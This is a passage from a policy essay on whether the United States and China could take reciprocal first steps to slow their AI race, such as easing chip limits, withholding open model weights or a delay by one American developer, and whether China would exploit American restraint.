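Both steps are safe and easy to see, but neither would prove much. Trump has already shown that he will postpone chip limits to keep a visit friendly, and China could withhold the weights while still racing by giving the models to its own researchers. China would give up slightly more, because open models win it users and influence abroad. Its step would also make the public safer immediately by keeping hacking tools from criminals. The American step would mainly reduce the suspicion that has made cooperation on AI difficult.

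Trump might not be able to keep his side of the exchange. The Straits Times quotes an analyst who expects Democrats to press for strict chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. If Congress passed them during the 90 days, Beijing would see that as a broken promise even though Trump had kept his word. Osgood wanted leaders to keep tight control over conciliation, which is difficult when several departments and a legislature can each impose restrictions.

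An open invitation creates another problem, because China could reply by relaxing its controls on gallium and germanium, minerals used in making chips. That would be restraint, and Osgood would have accepted it, but the exchange would have moved from AI to trade. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks that starting with something easy, such as farm trade, can build trust. It may, but a country that keeps its word on farm trade could still break it on AI. The initiator could accept any reply to its first step but make its larger steps depend on restraint in AI.

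### Whether China would exploit American restraint

If all the leading American developers slowed down, China could in theory carry on at full speed. Its government encourages faster AI development to raise industrial productivity, and by some measures Chinese models are already as capable as American ones. Chinese employees who discovered a secret project would have no free press to tell. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models, claims that China's Commerce Ministry called groundless. The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, which is reason to doubt that a signature alone would prevent cheating.

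This argument is much weaker against a delay by one company, because America's lead over China is the lead of its most advanced developer. If Anthropic waits six weeks while OpenAI continues, China gains at most Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, and nothing if OpenAI was already ahead. And if Chinese developers do rely on copying, withholding an American release slows them too.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, partly because they see none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race was constructed almost entirely by people associated with the United States. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts care as much about putting AI to use as about having the most capable model. Most of this evidence is public, so it can't rule out a secret project. If it is accurate, American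 restraint is safer than critics fear, but China also has less racing to give up in return.

China has its own reasons to be careful. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". A ruling party that guards its power so closely has good reason to mean it. But Beijing could fear American domination more than it fears losing control of AI, in which case it would slow down only if it expected the United States to do the same.

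Chinese officials can make the same argument against showing restraint first. Trump has said publicly that he won't allow anything to restrain American AI, so they have less need to guess whether the United States would keep racing if China held back.
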